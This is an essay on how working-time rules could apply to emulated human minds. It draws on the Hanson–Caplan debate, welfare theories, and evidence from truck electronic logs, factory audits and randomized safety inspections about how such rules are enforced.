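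It would be safer still if employers could not edit anyone. Chomanski imagines an implant that lets one person change another's mood, personality or intelligence. He argues that whether anyone may create such a power depends on how others can be expected to use it. Employers will be tempted to edit workers where doing so lowers the price of labour. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, proposes that emulations should have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on. An employer would then rent a worker's time without getting the means to edit her. Chomanski doubts that officials would enforce such a law faithfully, and a worker living on subsistence wages may have to rent her hardware. Even so, an owner who does not profit from her output has less reason to edit her.

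Self-chosen edits are harder to judge. Suppose a translator with savings, no debts and no pressure from anyone decides to stop wanting leisure. On the definition above, nobody has coerced her. But if she can now work without a break, she can undercut other translators until they make the same edit or lose their contracts. A ban would protect them but take away her choice. If the law requires everyone to take time off regardless of what they want, the edit gives her no such advantage, and there is much less reason to forbid it.

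Bostrom and Shulman recommend restricting "certain kinds of mental modifications" but do not list them. For rules on working time, the obvious candidates are edits, made or requested by an employer, to a worker's wish for time off, her memory of the hours she has lived, or her ability to complain, refuse and leave. A code could forbid these even when she consents, because they damage her ability to notice or report breaches of any other rule. Adjusting her mood to make work pleasant is a harder case, because she may really be better off. Other edits could be allowed if she consents and an earlier saved copy of her reviews them.

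### Choosing workers instead of changing them

Even if employers may not edit workers' minds, they can choose to copy only people who already want to work without rest. In his Econlib review, Caplan asks why employers would not mostly choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He adds in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners do not have to spend resources frightening them. Caplan does not think that emulations would be conscious, so this does not trouble him. Peter McCluskey, a reader of his post on slavery, raised a practical difficulty for owners who rely on threats, which is that a human who checks on a fast worker once a day leaves her unsupervised for about three of her years. That makes workers who need no supervision even more attractive.

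In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that competition would seek out the most productive combination of people, mental tweaks, training and work habits. But he says that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like. He also says that he read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and never found a claim that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs, and he asked Caplan for a citation. Hanson has the better evidence on personality, though it comes from people who can quit. The dispute matters less for a leisure rule, because a surgeon who would always rather operate than go home would not use a voluntary right to leisure, whether she was docile or witty and argumentative.

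Such people can be rare. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects between a few hundred and a thousand human brains to supply the whole emulated workforce. About eight billion people are alive, so a trait found in one person in eight million would yield about a thousand people, which would be enough if they also had the right skills and agreed to be scanned.

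Employers can also select among copies of one person. Suppose that willingness to work without rest follows a bell curve, and that differences in training make one worker's copies vary a tenth as much as people do. If the original worker was average, the keenest of 1,000 copies would be about 0.32 standard deviations above the average person. If the employer then copies her, trains the new batch and chooses again, the winner after ten rounds would be 3.2 standard deviations above average, or as keen as about one person in 1,700. Each copy inherits the whole difference, whereas a child would inherit only part of it. The original worker might not recognise her successor's attitude to work, even though nobody has edited it. A ban on editing should therefore treat repeated selection for willingness as an edit. Employers would still have to be allowed to choose the copy who is best at the job,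 and they would often claim to have done only that.

Selecting which people to copy is harder to forbid, because the person chosen has no grounds for complaint. She wanted the job, and her values came from her own childhood. The people who lose out are those nobody copies. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not generally wrong to design a mind's motives, and would regulate the creation of minds instead. They want any mind that can judge the matter to be likely to approve of having been created, and they would avoid creating one likely to be miserable even if it approved. Both conditions would allow the creation of a contented workaholic.

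A limit on copies per original would have less effect than it seems. If no person's copies could make up more than 0.01% of the workforce, employers would need at least 10,000 originals instead of 1,000, but they could still find that many people with a trait that occurs in one person in 800,000. A limit strict enough to make employers use people with ordinary attitudes to leisure would also exclude most of the best workers. Rules could require employers to justify their selection criteria, but willingness to work is clearly relevant to any job.

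The simplest answer is to make time off compulsory. If everyone must take four hours off for every eight worked, an employer gains no extra hours by copying people who don't want time off. The employer could still prefer workers who spend those hours thinking about their jobs, and a code can hardly prevent that. The rule would also apply to people who don't want time off, so it needs a justification other than their present wishes.

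### Existing law on mental integrity

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. Under the amendment, legislators must also give special protection to brain activity and the information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, later bought a headset that records the brain's electrical signals and sued its American maker, Emotiv, over the storage of his data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. The court also held that using such data for research requires separate, express consent.

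The constitutional wording is broad enough to cover implanted beliefs, erased memories and conditioning by distress, at least when the victim is human. But the ruling concerned reading a brain, not changing one. An emulated worker would first have to persuade a court that she is a person. If she failed, the court might treat her as brain data belonging to the human who was scanned. Girardi's remedy, deleting the data, would then delete the worker, and that human could demand it if he came to regret the scan.

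UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and it insists on explicit consent and transparency. But it does not bind governments, and it covers tools that measure or alter a nervous system, which an emulation does not have in the ordinary sense. Its reliance on consent would also not solve the problems that arise when an employer can manufacture that consent.

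Neither of these texts deals with selection. The article on physical and mental integrity in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights comes closer. In medicine and biology, it requires free and informed consent and prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings and eugenic practices, "in particular those aiming at the selection of persons". Read literally, that phrase describes an employer copying only people willing to work without rest. But the Charter's official explanations connect it with organised programmes such as forced sterilisation. The Charter also mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so an emulated worker probably could not rely on it against a private company.

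## Would workers who love their work gain from compulsory leisure?

If employers copy the people who most want to work, a law requiring time off will mostly cover workers who never asked for it. Whether it benefits them depends partly on how they feel while working.

### Which mood gets the most work done?

Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against imagining oneself in the worker's place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but their reaction is poor evidence of how a mind adjusted for the job would feel. Surveys of living humans are only slightly better evidence. People worldwide rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom thinks that digital equivalents of drugs or neurosurgery would make an emulation's mood easy to adjust. In an unregulated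 market, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made workers most productive.

Nobody knows which mood is most productive. Perhaps cheerfulness evolved to advertise good health and good standing in the group, so that people are now happier than efficiency requires. Perhaps joyful workers are prone to creative leaps that most employers don't want, and an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes gets more done. Bostrom's worst case is a runner gasping on a steep treadmill, whose next break is 49 years away and will also be her death. In his best case, emulations never fall ill, work in mountaintop palaces that cost almost nothing to simulate, and feel a joyful eagerness because it turns out to be the most productive mood. He predicts neither, but he concludes that someone should be able to intervene if things go badly, and that it could be desirable to provide a way to die for those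 whose lives have become permanently worse than not existing.

If mood is as adjustable as Bostrom thinks, time off is an expensive way to make workers happy. Suppose the most productive mood is grim and a pleasant one lowers output by 5%. A law requiring the pleasant mood would raise the cost of work by about 5%. Requiring four hours off in every 24 would raise it by 20%, without improving workers' mood during the other twenty hours. The danger of a mood law is that it would put employers in charge of their workers' moods. And if Hanson is right that only a limited set of tweaks would work, happiness would depend less on adjustment and more on whom employers copy.

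### Hanson and Caplan on life at subsistence

Hanson expects that most emulations would be glad to exist, partly because productive people tend to be happier. He also thinks they would not feel low in status for being poor, because nearly everyone would be poor. He expects automation to leave most jobs at least modestly challenging. He notes that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago.

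In his Econlib review, Caplan asks whether that would comfort a middle-class parent whose child was about to join them. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that "worth remembering" does not mean "don't worry", and that it isn't his job to make readers like the future he describes.

Hanson argued in 1994 that selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short. Such a worker could feel wretched most of the time and still be glad to be alive, so her gladness would not show which of Bostrom's two cases she was in.

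The two economists disagree most sharply about slavery. Hanson says he never claimed that emulations would not be slaves, only that there is no good reason to expect most of them to be. Caplan argues that pain would motivate workers who cannot quit, and he adds two points on Bet On It. First, he says labour camps produced little because their main purpose was to crush enemies. Second, he says slave owners have had to guess what each slave could do, which makes harsh quotas wasteful because an owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile would lose nine slaves in ten. An owner of emulations could test a few copies and set the quota at what they can achieve. This is Caplan's best point, though it applies only to tasks regular enough to have a known maximum.

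Hanson's Overcoming Bias survey of the economics of slavery found that owners often gave slaves in complex jobs some discretion and some income of their own. He expects most emulated work to be complex, and he sees little profit in owning someone who earns barely more than she costs to run. Some of his history is shaky. He puts slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, but the 1860 census counted nearly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. The blog post *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) criticized the survey as too quick and some of its statements as simply wrong.

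Caplan also doubts that the law would help. He predicts on Econlib (2016) that humans would treat emulations about as they treat videogame characters. Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone scanned and thereby killed them against their will. That gives more protection to the first generation than to later copies.

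Caplan and Hanson both put great weight on whether a worker can leave. Caplan thinks terror works when she can't, and Hanson writes that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a free job resembles slavery. A worker on a subsistence wage with no other offer is in much the same position as one who can't legally quit.

In a review that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander fears that employers, even without being cruel, might use stimulants and suppress sexual desire until workers never want to think about anything except the task. Hanson objects that breaks raise productivity whatever a worker's motivation, and that a wandering mind finds problems a focused one would miss. He adds that Alexander himself has a demanding full-time job, writes long essays on top of it, and is the sort of person employers would copy. But Alexander writes those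 essays when he is off duty, on subjects he chooses, and he could not write them if he had to spend that time on his employer's tasks. His example therefore does more to show the value of time off than to show that people can live well without it.

### A proofreader who would rather not stop

An emulated proofreader who needs no sleep might check contracts 24 hours a day, enjoy it, and never want to do anything else. A new law might then forbid her to work for eight hours in every 24. The three main kinds of philosophical theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it differ on whether this law would help her.

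According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain affect a worker's welfare. Suppose an emulated worker gets 6 units of pleasure from an hour of work and 4 from an hour off. A law requiring eight hours off a day then reduces her pleasure by 16 units a day. The rest makes up for this loss only if it makes her 16 remaining working hours more pleasant by an average of one unit each.

The proofreader might also be wrong about what she enjoys. Hanson, in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib and disagrees with, cites research in which people expected to choose money over leisure, sleep and friends even though they expected the choice to make them less happy. The gap between wanting and enjoying could be wider for her than for most people, because her employer chose her for how much she wants to work without checking whether she enjoys it.

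Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the simplest version, the law harms the proofreader even if she enjoys her free evenings. Other versions count only the desires she would keep if she knew the alternatives well. She may never have had a free evening since she was copied, but she remembers a human life with many of them, so it is hard to argue that she prefers work only because she doesn't know what leisure is like.

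An objective-list theory says that some things, perhaps friendship, knowledge and play, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. In *Is it good for them too?*, Petersen (2016) applies all three kinds of theory to intelligent robots built for sex. He argues that such robots could have lives full of pleasure and satisfied desire, and that it would take an objective list to give them a reason to spend a night off seeing *Hamlet*. He also notes the standard complaint that it is hard to say what belongs on the list and why. Even if the list includes intellectual fulfilment, a robot might find it in the work.

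An objective-list theorist should care what the job is. A research mathematician may get knowledge, challenge and good company from her work, while a proofreader of standard contracts gets little of any. The case for compulsory time off is therefore stronger for the proofreader, even if the two enjoy their work equally. But the law can only give her the time, and she could spend all of it thinking about proofreading.

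Petersen warns that intuitions about these robots come from imagining humans in their place. The robots would lack a primate's appetite for status and lasting bonds, so they might not miss anything. That defence is much weaker for an emulated worker, who began as a human and still has those appetites unless someone removed them.

### Wanting to serve, and learning to want less

Petersen (2011) has also given the fullest defence of making people who want to serve, in *Designing People to Serve*, which argues by small steps. Building an ordinary person with a machine seems no worse than in vitro fertilisation. It then seems no worse to build a person who loves mathematics, one who loves to help others, or one who is as thrilled by clean laundry as humans are by a good meal. For several of these steps, Petersen imagines that natural selection produces an identical person in the distant future.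 Nobody would call that person unfree, so it would be odd to say it of her machine-made duplicate. The duplicate can also reflect on her desires and resist them, as Gandhi resisted hunger.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza object to AI that has human-like capacities and a built-in desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. They want such minds to be free to explore other values. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing willing servants with moral status would violate their autonomy. Chomanski thinks that making such servants may well be immoral but that criminal law should not forbid it, except perhaps where the servants are extremely servile.

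Petersen's argument covers fewer emulated workers than it first seems to. He says it would be wrong to take someone with human desires and brainwash her into having a servant's desires, because that thwarts her earlier ones. An employer does this by editing a worker until she loves proofreading, but not by finding a person who already loves it.

The purpose of the work matters too. Bradley and Saad take up Schwitzgebel and Garza's point that a mind which gladly destroys itself for something trivial lacks self-respect, so creating it is wrong. A short-lived copy who is happy to end after checking one invoice seems a clear case of this, but a copy who ends after finding the fault in a failing dam is harder to judge.

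The freedom to explore other values is also a reason to give contented workers time off. Someone who never stops working has no chance to find out whether she would care about anything else. But this justifies far less than eight hours off a day. Thirty free days after every five subjective years of work might be enough, and would raise the cost of a worked hour by less than 2%.

Some workers may have stopped wanting evenings because they could never afford any. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences, and the usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. With humans it is hard to tell an adaptive preference from a real taste. With an emulated worker there is a test. Someone could start a copy of her, give the copy enough money to run for a subjective year without a job, and see what she does. If she takes up painting in the second month,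 poverty probably explains much of the original's contentment. (The tester would then owe the painter a future.)

The proofreader might well have loved work since childhood, and her employer might have picked her for that reason. If so, nothing distorted her preferences, and the argument from adaptive preferences gives no reason to override them.

### Is the rule paternalism?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. A compulsory limit on working hours is not paternalistic when workers want evenings off but would lose their contracts to cheaper rivals if they took them. The limit gives them something they already want and cannot get by acting alone.

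If the law is meant to improve the proofreader's life, it faces a serious objection, because hedonism and desire theories both suggest that it makes her life worse. Lawmakers could answer that they limit her hours to stop her from undercutting everyone else, not to help her. The law would then burden her for the benefit of others, as a tax does, and the question would be whether they gain enough to justify it.

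Suppose her rivals have the opposite tastes, getting 4 units from an hour of work and 6 from an hour off. Each of them gains 16 units a day from the law, the same amount she loses, so if we simply add up gains and losses, the law does more good than harm as long as people like them outnumber people like her. Without a law, they would not stay in the majority for long. A limit would therefore benefit most of the workers it covers if it were adopted early, while the workforce still has ordinary human tastes, but would burden most of them if it were adopted after years of selection.

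### Fewer workers with better lives

The second objection concerns people who would never exist. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson argues that universal abundance is possible only with strict limits on population growth, so existing people would enjoy it at the expense of those who don't yet exist. A leisure rule could have the same effect by raising the price of labour, which leads employers to buy less of it and make fewer copies.

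Whether compulsory leisure reduces the number of workers depends on how much less work buyers purchase when the price rises. If 1,000 workers who never stop each cost *c* per subjective hour to run, eight compulsory hours off in 24 raise the price of a worked hour from *c* to 1.5*c*. If buyers then purchase a third less work, they spend as much as before, which still supports 1,000 workers. If they purchase only a fifth less, they spend 20% more, which supports 1,200. The population falls only if they cut purchases by more than a third, which is most likely where software or foreign labour can do the same job.

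Suppose it does fall by a third, and the workers like some time off. On an invented scale where zero is a life barely worth living, the rule raises the value of each worker's day from 4 to 5.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 667 |
| Value of each worker's day | 4 | 5 |
| Average value | 4 | 5 |
| Total value | 4,000 | 3,335 |

Someone who wants the largest possible total should reject this rule, which would increase the total only if it raised the value of a day above 6. Someone who cares about the average should accept it, as should anyone who thinks that not creating a happy person harms nobody, since 667 people gain and the other 333 never exist. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* presents arguments of this kind, which hold that suffering is bad and worth preventing, but that missing pleasure is a problem only when an existing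 being is deprived of it.

These views disagree about the rule only when workers' lives are worth living without it and better with it. All three favor the rule if the 1,000 workers are on Bostrom's treadmill and the rule makes their lives worth living, and all three oppose it if the workers are all like the proofreader. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest if he is right that emulations would have decent lives without the rule.

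Bostrom and Shulman accept having somewhat fewer digital minds. They argue that profit-seeking firms and states may lack the sympathy parents have for their children, so someone must regulate the creation of digital minds to prevent lives that would not be good enough.

Who is harmed depends on when the rule takes effect. If the 1,000 workers already exist, 333 of them lose their jobs and perhaps their lives, which under every theory differs from 333 people never being born. A government could avoid this by halting new copies and phasing the rule in while the economy grows. If the wage bill doubled every four weeks, it could cover all 1,000 workers in about 16 clock days, which workers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as more than 40 years.

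### A rule for the sake of other people's values

A law could also aim to preserve people who care about things other than work. Bostrom treats their survival as a public good, and on that view the law could be justified even if the proofreader doesn't want leisure. If it leaves her worse off, it fails as a law meant to benefit her, but it may still protect variety by removing the price advantage that would let her copies replace everyone else.

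That purpose, however, only requires that her employer gain no advantage from her working without rest. If the law let her give up her eight hours off, a tax of 0.5*c* on each hour she worked would make her as expensive to employ as a rival who took them. She could then keep her contracts without putting pressure on her rivals to give up their time off.

Equal prices would not guarantee variety either. If most wages go to a thousand clans, the workforce has only about a thousand original personalities, whatever hours they work. And a person who spends the evening thinking about contracts may still do better work than one who spends it playing the cello. Protecting variety would require a limit on the number of copies of each original, as well as a rule on hours.

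### A right to rest, a duty to rest, or a right to leave

| | A worker who would rather not stop | A worker who wants evenings but can't afford them | A worker whose life is miserable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to time off | Gives it up and loses nothing | Loses contracts to rivals who give it up | Gets some relief if she dares to claim it |
| Duty to take time off | Loses hours of work she enjoys | Gets her evenings | Gets some relief, then goes back |
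| Right to quit | Never uses it | Can leave, but only for a similar job | Can get out |

A right to leisure that workers can give up helps least those who need it most. Making leisure a duty would help them more, but it would leave the proofreader worse off. The tax on unbroken work is a compromise, but it relies on her choice being genuine, and an employer who can influence what she wants has a reason to make her choose work. A short mandatory break, such as the thirty days every five years, would at least give her regular chances to reconsider.

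A right to quit protects against something different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the digital minds that may exist. Sentient ones should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and have some ability to say that they want to leave their current circumstances. A worker who can say this must also be able to leave and have somewhere to go. If she can leave, Caplan's argument for terror no longer works.

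The right to quit does little to give a worker more leisure. If every employer offers only unbroken work, changing jobs won't give her any more time off. Hanson notes that emulations who fall on hard times could run more slowly and stay free. That might let her wait for a better offer, but it would not by itself give her much more free time.

Copying also weakens the right to quit. Suppose a worker on Bostrom's treadmill takes the escape hatch at noon. Her employer can restart her from a state saved that morning, and she won't remember having wanted to die. The right to quit would also have to cover the saved state, so that nobody could restart it until someone outside the firm had found out why she left.

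## What does the enforcement of human working-time rules show?

Any limit on an emulated worker's hours would depend on a record of the hours she had lived, and her employer would usually keep that record. Employers of human workers also often keep the records that could be used against them. Studies of trucking, clothing factories and workplace safety show what happens when the law requires such records to be automated or when inspectors check them.

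### A duty to record hours

A bank clerk who leaves at 11 p.m. and starts again at 8 a.m. has had nine hours off, two fewer than the EU's daily rest rule requires. But if the bank records neither time, she has to prove the violation with old emails and her colleagues' memories.

In case C-55/18, the Spanish trade union CCOO asked Spain's National High Court to declare that Deutsche Bank's Spanish company had to record its employees' daily hours. The union argued that such a system would make it possible to check whether the bank was keeping to the agreed hours, according to the press release *Member States must require employers to set up a system* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019). The Court of Justice agreed. It reasoned, as Zahn (2019) explains in *Do Employers Need to Record Working Time?*, that without a recording system nobody can reliably establish how many hours someone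 worked, when she worked them, or how many were overtime. Neither side can then verify that the employer has respected the worker's rights, and she will find it excessively difficult to enforce them. Member states must therefore make employers set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system (Zahn, 2019).

This is a legal argument about what makes a right enforceable. It does not show that people work shorter hours once a record-keeping system exists, and employers can still falsify the records.

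### Electronic logs in trucks

Since December 2017 the United States has required nearly all semi-trucks to carry an electronic device that logs the driver's working hours and is harder to manipulate than a paper logbook. The government had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the rule worked.

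The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that researchers analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years before the mandate, so the researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group. If violations fell at small carriers but not at these eight, the mandate was the likely cause.

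Single-truck carriers had 43% fewer violations of the hours limits after the rule took effect. Enforcement mattered as well as the device. According to early results reported by Supply Chain Dive, inspectors found an hours violation in 6% of inspections before the rule, 3.8% while the government enforced it lightly, and 2.5% under strict enforcement.

But single-truck carriers also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. The researchers think drivers were trying to cover more miles, and so earn more, in the hours they had left. If a driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours now has to stop after 11, they must average about 65 miles per hour instead of 60 to go the same distance. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have risen. An early estimate in Heavy Duty Trucking put the increase at 11.6% for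 independent owner-operators, but the published paper's conclusion is more cautious.

The study covers less than nine months under the new rule, and the eight control carriers differ from a one-truck business in many ways besides their logs. Hours violations are also hard to count, because inspectors find them largely by reading the log, and a well-forged log shows none. The increase in speeding suggests that the fall in hours was at least partly real, since drivers who could still work as long as they liked would have had less reason to hurry.

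Some carriers tamper with the new logs. In November 2026 the federal regulator removed 133 devices from its registry in a crackdown on fraud (Garner-Bunch (2026), *Cracking down on fraud*). The industry's main association then called for independent certification of the devices and closer oversight of their providers (Lockridge (2026), *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). People in other countries can also edit drivers' records, a weakness that a bill in Congress targets (FleetOwner (2026), *GHOSTRUCK Act introduced to strengthen ELD record oversight*).

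A Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance study found that carriers cited for tampering with electronic logging devices (ELDs) had a crash rate nearly 56% higher than others (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*). The study used results from Roadcheck, a roadside inspection campaign (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). It does not establish that tampering causes crashes, because a carrier that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes. The link is still useful to inspectors, since a falsified log is a good reason to check everything else.

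Firms can also avoid the device legally by using trucks from before 2000, which do not need one. FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) affirms this exemption, and the University of Arkansas summary raises the question of whether some firms use old trucks because of it. A code for emulated workers that exempted older emulation software could similarly give firms a reason to keep using that software.

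The logs also gave employers a new way to watch their drivers. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the rule to a law requiring everyone to own a phone, which in practice would mean a smartphone with a camera and GPS. Trucking companies had to buy the devices and could then use them for much broader surveillance. A compulsory log of an emulated worker's leisure would carry the same risk unless it recorded only how long she was off duty.

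### Factory audits

Clothing brands hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct that includes limits on working hours. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations expert at Cornell University, studied more than 40,000 of these audits in 12 countries and found that 45% relied on unreliable or falsified information, according to AsiaGlobal Online. In China and India, more than half of 31,652 audits over seven years did so. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands’ efforts to police their supply chains aren’t working* adds that the unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. In one case, an auditing firm reached very different conclusions about the same supplier in the same period.

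These figures probably understate the problem, because they include only the falsifications that somebody noticed. They also come from countries and industries where brands were worried enough to pay for audits, so they are a poor guide to how often employers in general falsify records.

An auditor can also have reasons to overlook violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with each other to separate the auditors' influence from differences between factories.

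| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor had visited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team included both men and women, not only men | 7% more |
| The most highly trained auditor had taken one more course | About 2% more |
| The visit was unannounced | About 3% more, which could be chance |

Trust may explain the effect of mixed teams. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women, most managers were men, and the women spoke more openly to other women. The weak result for unannounced visits is more surprising, since an announced visit gave the factory several weeks to prepare. Perhaps factories with false records keep them ready all year.

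The study counts only the violations that auditors reported, and it is not an experiment. But the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that lenient auditors went to better factories. An experiment with pollution auditors in India tested the effect of payment more directly. According to D3 at Harvard, some plants chose and paid their own auditor, while others got one at random who was paid from a common pool. Short and colleagues cite this research among the evidence that auditors are more lenient towards clients who pay them.

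Even the largest of these effects is much smaller than Kuruvilla's 45%. Changing who pays the auditor would help, but an honest auditor would still reach the wrong conclusion from a false time sheet. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

### Random safety inspections

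It is hard to tell whether government inspections work, because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Those workplaces have high injury rates to begin with, and their rates usually fall after a bad year whether or not anyone visits. California avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). They found no loss of jobs or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to close.

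The researchers counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, rather than rely on employers' injury logs. Levine (2012) explains why in his testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries that the employer had previously failed to record. After the government fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

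California's result covers only single-site firms with at least ten employees in dangerous industries. The same researchers later studied a larger federal programme, which used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, narrowly missing statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the difference probably arises because a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were, which reduces the measured effect of being chosen.

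Unlike the California study, the federal one had to rely on injury reports from employers themselves. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel) describes two safeguards in its appendix. The government checked a random sample of these reports against the employers' logs and imposed large fines for false ones. It also put some employers on its list for unannounced inspections because they had reported very few injuries or had not responded.

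Most other research finds that inspections help, but estimates of how much vary. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). The studies differed so much that this average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular programme, and most were not randomised. One American study in the review found that companies caught breaking safety rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states.

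### Software that detected the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that behaved differently under inspection. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because it correctly measured what the cars emitted in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

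### Which safeguards would work for emulated workers?

Most of these safeguards rely on something about human workers or physical workplaces that employers cannot easily change.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Does that hold for emulated workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to record hours | The worker remembers her hours and can dispute a false record | Not if the employer can reset or edit her |
| Electronic log | Trucks have to use public roads, where inspectors can stop them | No, the work never leaves the computer |
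| Auditor the employer neither pays nor knows | Auditors respond to money and familiarity | Yes |
| Unannounced visit | Hiding a violation takes longer than walking in | Not at high running speeds |
| Injury claims | Harm leaves traces that outsiders record | No, a reset removes them |
| Test under ordinary conditions | The product cannot tell that someone is measuring it | Only if the inspector can measure without the employer's software detecting it |

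A human worker can go home and keep a diary, see a doctor, or meet a union official her manager doesn't know about. An emulated worker might spend her evenings on the same hardware she works on, where her employer could read or delete anything she wrote. The Court's argument for recording hours is therefore stronger for emulated workers. The record supports a bank clerk's own account of what happened, but it may be the only account left if an emulated worker's memory has been reset. Giving her access to the record would not be enough, because she could not tell whether it was complete, so someone outside the firm would have to keep it.

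Surprise inspections would protect emulated workers less than they protect factory workers. If an inspector waits five minutes at reception, managers running at 1,000 times human speed have three and a half subjective days to prepare. They could pause every exhausted worker and start rested copies in their place. The several weeks' notice that factories get before an announced audit would give these managers more than 50 subjective years. The inspector would have to run at a comparable speed and already have access to the hardware when the inspection began.

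American employers may not punish workers for reporting an injury, but many workers still find it difficult to tell a supervisor about one, according to the review *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*. Copying could make it easier for emulated workers to speak safely. An inspector could copy a randomly chosen worker to a computer outside the firm and interview the copy there, without the employer learning whom he had picked or what she said. The original worker would face no retaliation, though the inspector would have a duty to let the copy go on living. The copy could speak without fear, but she could not report anything her employer had erased from her memory.

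The findings about auditors carry over most directly to emulated workplaces because they concern the people doing the checking. A common fund could pay inspectors of these workplaces, just as it paid pollution auditors in India. If the inspectors were emulations too, an agency could copy its best-trained inspector and send each firm a copy who had never visited it. The agency could also afford far more inspections than governments carry out today. In 71% of the 75 countries for which Schubert and colleagues cite data, inspectors visited fewer than half of the workplaces they were supposed to cover. If an hour of inspection cost the same as an hour of the worker's own running time, one subjective hour of inspection for every 1,000 hours of work would add only 0.1% to the cost of unbroken work. The risk is that every copy would share the same flaws in judgement and could be deceived in the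 same way.

Employers would also look for whatever the rules did not measure, as truck drivers did when they made up for lost hours by speeding. Running an emulated worker faster would not get around a limit on subjective hours, but an employer could demand more intense work in each hour, run unlogged copies, or edit workers to need less rest. Moving the work abroad would be even easier, because an employer of emulated workers needs only a computer there and a copy of the file, whereas an American company that shifts its violations to another state needs a workplace there. Regulators would therefore need a count of all running copies and a record of edits as well as a log of hours, and regulators in different countries would have to share what they found.

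## Could an inspector tell real compliance from a faked version?

An inspector who asks an emulated worker about her hours may get an honest answer that is wrong. Before certifying that an employer has followed the rules, the inspector would have to establish four facts:

1. Every running copy is on the employer's list.
2. The declared speeds and hours are true.
3. Workers lived through their time off and were free to choose what to do with it.
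4. Nobody altered their memories or desires in a way the rules forbid.

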